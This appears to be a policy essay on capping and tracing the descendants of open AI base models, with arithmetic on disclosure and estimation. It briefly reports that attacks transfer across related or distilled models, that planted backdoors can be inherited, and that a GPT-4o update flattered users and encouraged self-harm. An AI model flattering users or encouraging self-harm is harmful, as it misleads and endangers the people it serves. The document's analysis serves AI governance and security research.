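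Related models seem to share weaknesses to attack. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that attacks developed on a public base model worked better on its fine-tunes than attacks developed on unrelated models did.

Distillation can spread weaknesses between models with different bases. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many different attacks it took to compromise every model in a group. For eight models from five developers, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after all eight had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after they had also trained on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. A cap that counted only descent by weights would therefore leave out models that may share weaknesses through distillation.

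### Different bases make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points, and sharing a developer added 6.6. Models with the same architecture don't necessarily share weights. Pairs of more accurate models made the same errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

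Model family made even less difference in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested small models on estimating quantities. On the main set of questions, the errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model. Models from the same family were not distinguishably closer to each other than to other models.

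Two models with the same base can behave very differently. *aiXamine* (2026) found that models with the same base architecture but different safety training often differed more in safety and usefulness than models from separate developers did.

The case for limiting descendants is strongest for faults that are copied with the file or the weights, such as hidden code or a planted backdoor. It is much weaker for ordinary mistakes, which probably arise largely because developers train on similar data with similar methods.

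### Donors and models compared

Donor limits often fail, but they at least rely on conditions that mostly don't exist for open models:

| | Sperm and egg donors | Open base models |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | a bank or clinic handles each treatment, except in private donations | anyone with the file can make a child without asking |
| Observable birth | a clinic can record a pregnancy or a child | a training run can save a new version every hour, and its maker may publish none of them |
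| Cost of a copy | supply is limited and treatment is expensive | copying a 14-gigabyte file costs almost nothing |
| Descendants of descendants | the limits count a donor's children but not the grandchildren | a child can have its own children the same day, and they may inherit its faults |
| Several parents | every child has two genetic parents | a merge can have many parents, and a student also has a teacher |
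| Borders | banks ship physical samples and can keep delivery records | downloads cross borders instantly and often anonymously |

Most importantly, an open model has no gatekeeper. A sperm bank can refuse to supply a thirteenth family because only the bank has the donor's sperm. The developer of an open model gives up that power when it releases the model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. OpenAI rolled back its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people download over three million times a month.

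Merges would also make any quota hard to define. If a merge counted in full against every parent, merging five models would use up five places. If it counted in proportion to each parent's share, a parent with a 5% share would lose only a twentieth of a place, even if the merge inherited a serious fault from it.

The main argument for donor limits today is that donor-conceived people have an interest in a manageable number of half-siblings, while a cap on a model's descendants would have to be justified by its effect on users and the public.

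### Ten children each

A limit on direct children does little to limit a family. Suppose each model may have ten children. Over five generations, the base model can have

10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 descendants.

A sixth generation would bring the total to 1,111,110. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models. If each of them started its own family, the same rule would allow about 510,000 descendants in three generations, more than three times the number Hugging Face counted in August 2026.

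The rule would also lead to longer chains of descent. Somebody who found that the base model already had its ten permitted children could fine-tune one of those children, or an exact copy of the base model under another name. Longer chains are harder to trace. If makers record each link 90% of the time, a grandchild's full lineage will be on record 81% of the time, but that of a model five steps from the base only 59% of the time.

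A limit on the whole family would close the loophole, but enforcing it requires the complete family graph. To enforce a limit of 1,000, for example, a hub would have to count every descendant, including those on other sites and inside companies. A single blank parent field near the top of the graph can hide a whole branch, as it could in IBM's Granite 3.1 family.

### For and against a cap

The best argument for a cap is that it would limit the damage from any inherited fault, even one nobody had found yet. Safety testers can only look for problems they have thought of. A cap would also mean fewer people to warn once a fault was found. The argument is strongest where several models are supposed to check one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that if all the agents in a system share a base, the backups can fail on the same inputs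 as the agents they are meant to replace.

The closest thing to a demand for such limits comes from finance. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), a study of AI financial advisers built on a few shared models, cites Nagaraj and Lee, who argue that diversification can't remove the risk from shared base models. Nagaraj and Lee call for structural prevention, which is a broader idea than a cap on the number of descendants.

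One objection to a cap is that safer versions would count toward it, and a corrected model usually arrives late, after other people have taken the places. Han and Takahashi developed a small patch that raised the average safety score of the Llama relatives by about 8.5 points. Published once as an adapter, the patch would take one place, but if someone merged it into all eight relatives and published the results, it would take eight. Quantized copies would take even more places, since they make up most of Granite 3.1's direct children. A regulator could exempt repairs and copies, but would then have to decide which uploads qualified, and a malicious maker could label anything a repair. A competitor could also fill a rival's quota with worthless uploads.

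Another objection is that the number of files says little about exposure. A thousand fine-tunes with 100 users each reach 100,000 people, while one descendant inside a popular app may reach 100 million. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that 2,875 models, those that appeared in the weekly top 200 at some point between June 2020 and August 2025, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. (Hugging Face's figure of 200 models for the same share probably refers to this weekly list.)

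Models without safeguards have spread in the same pattern. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 models whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, along with 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 for each original. Applications built on these models increased when the models became easier to install, several months before uploads rose most sharply. The copies stay available after a hub removes the original, so a cap introduced now would not affect those already in circulation.

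More variety may not prevent the failures people worry about. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. When every employer ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview anywhere, though some of those were presumably poor candidates. If the employers had ranked them at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm for every decision in a field makes this kind of exclusion more likely, and they warn against relying on a quick analogy with crops.

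A cap would damage the records needed to enforce it, which should be enough reason to reject it. Most makers who name a parent model today do so voluntarily. If naming the parent could get an upload rejected, many would leave the field blank or say they had trained the model from scratch. Investigators would then find it harder to warn people about inherited faults, so the cap would make the original problem worse.

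### Limits that could work

A developer can limit the number of descendants while it controls the weights. If a company lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers and keeps the resulting weights there, it knows about every fine-tuned version and can switch them all off if it discovers a fault. A company could also supply its weights to, say, 50 named hospitals under contracts that forbid passing them on, with a different watermark in each copy. These arrangements resemble a sperm bank's limit on the number of families per donor. They would stop working if a copy leaked, and they wouldn't prevent someone from training another model on the original's answers.

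A regulator concerned about shared failure could instead limit any one base model's share of a critical service. That share should reflect the number of people or transactions that depend on the base model, not the number of files. *Economies of Open Intelligence* measures the concentration of downloads with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, so it is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with many small suppliers.

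Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of a country's software for handling emergency calls. Measured by supplier, the index is

5 × 0.2² = 0.20.

If four of the five products descend from the same base model, the index measured by base is

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

The market looks competitive to a buyer who sees only the suppliers' names, yet one fault could disable four-fifths of the service. The regulator needs only the five products' lineages to discover this, which is far easier than tracking every file on a hub. It can make disclosure of those lineages a condition of the contract.

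A share limit still wouldn't prevent mistakes that different base models share. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), using more varied models from more providers did not address the main cause of correlated failures. The paper recommends that regulators measure how strongly the errors of deployed models are correlated. It acknowledges that real markets may behave differently, but testing all five emergency systems on the same difficult calls would be cheap and would reveal shared errors whatever their cause. A regulator could also require each service to keep a working backup built on a different base model, which would protect against a fault in the main one without limiting market share.

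### Three duties to disclose

The most useful rule would require makers to name the direct parents of any model they publish or sell access to, including any teacher models. Almost every maker could comply, because they have to load a parent's weights to fine-tune it or collect a teacher's answers to distil it. A maker who inherited a file without records could answer "unknown". EU law already requires makers to name the parent in a public summary, but only if they modify a model heavily enough to become its provider. Requiring only the parent's name for smaller changes would add little burden.

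Chae and colleagues propose a broader disclosure that would also cover synthetic training data and feedback from other models. They consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden companies without informing anyone. They reply that people who build on models are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This reply is persuasive for a parent model's exact name and file hash, which software can read, but less so for long descriptions that people have to write and study.

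As with signed records, a hub can check a declared parent by comparing weights, but it can't check a teacher or spot a skipped generation this way. A dishonest maker can claim to have trained from scratch, omit the teacher or publish elsewhere. Chae and colleagues suggest that hubs could remove or delist models linked to repeated misuse, and the same penalty would suit makers who repeatedly lie about a parent. Required disclosure serves nearly every purpose of tracing, particularly warning users, enforcing licences and screening purchases by origin.

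The law could also require hubs to publish the number of descendants of each base model. Only a few large sites would have to comply, and they already hold the data. The law would need to define what counts as a descendant, because Hugging Face's two totals for Qwen in March 2026 differed by almost 90,000. A useful report would separate direct children from later generations, and quantized copies from fine-tunes. It would also give download counts, with each download credited both to the model itself and to its base. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts at most one download per user per day, which removes some automated traffic.

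Researchers could check the totals by recounting the public metadata. A hub has little reason to lie, but its figures would omit every undeclared child, and a developer could inflate its own total by uploading duplicates. Published counts would mainly help researchers study how models spread and regulators choose which base models to examine most closely. They wouldn't show whether a particular company had copied a model.

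The duty on base developers to report known descendants is the weakest of the three. A company that hosts fine-tuning or licenses its weights privately can comply easily because it has a customer list, but the developer of an open model has little more information than the hub does. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most-downloaded language model families released in 2025, and none of the reports mentioned any method for tracing or identifying copies.

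An auditor could compare a developer's report with its contracts and payment records. But if developers had to report only the descendants they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for others. Requiring regular searches of public hubs would reduce this problem, but though a large company could afford them, a university group might not. A sensible law would therefore require developers to report only their customers and licensees, and let them report the names confidentially. The reports would mainly be useful in an emergency, when the developer of a faulty model needs to reach companies whose private versions aren't on any public list.

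### Estimating what nobody declared

Even a well-enforced disclosure rule would miss some models. A regulator could estimate how many by comparing two lists, as ecologists do when they estimate a fish population from two catches. Suppose 600 models on a hub declare that they descend from a certain base, and a separate test detects 500 descendants. If 400 models are on both lists, the declared list contains 400/500, or 80%, of the detected models. If it also contains 80% of all the descendants, their total number is

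600 / 0.80 = 600 × 500 / 400 = 750.

The two lists together contain 700 different models (600 + 500 − 400), so about 50 descendants are on neither. About 150 are undeclared, including the 100 that the test has already found. If the method's assumptions hold, chance would move the estimated total by only about 20 in either direction.

The main assumption is that declared models are no easier to detect than undeclared ones. In reality, they probably are. A maker who names the parent is likely to have made an ordinary fine-tune that still resembles it, while a maker who hides the parent may also have disguised the model. The same lists could then come from a much larger family:

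| Makers | Actual descendants | Declared | Detected | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 500 | 450 | 417 | 375 |
| Secretive | 500 | 150 | 83 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 400 |

The estimate is still 750, although there are really 1,000 descendants. False alarms make the estimate too high. If 50 of the 500 detected models were unrelated to the base, and none of them was on the declared list, the corrected estimate would be 600 × 450 / 400 = 675. A regulator should therefore confirm the detected models by comparing weights before calculating the estimate.

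Private models are a more serious problem because they can't appear on either list. A company that fine-tunes the base for its own staff doesn't declare the result on a hub, and a test of the hub's files can't detect it. Whether there are 20 such models or 20,000, the lists still contain 600 and 500 models, with 400 on both, and the estimate remains 750, because the method can estimate only the number of descendants on the hub.

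To count private descendants, a regulator would need the power to inspect randomly chosen companies. If inspectors visited 200 companies in a sector and found private descendants of the base model at 30, they could estimate that about 15% of companies in the sector had at least one, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.
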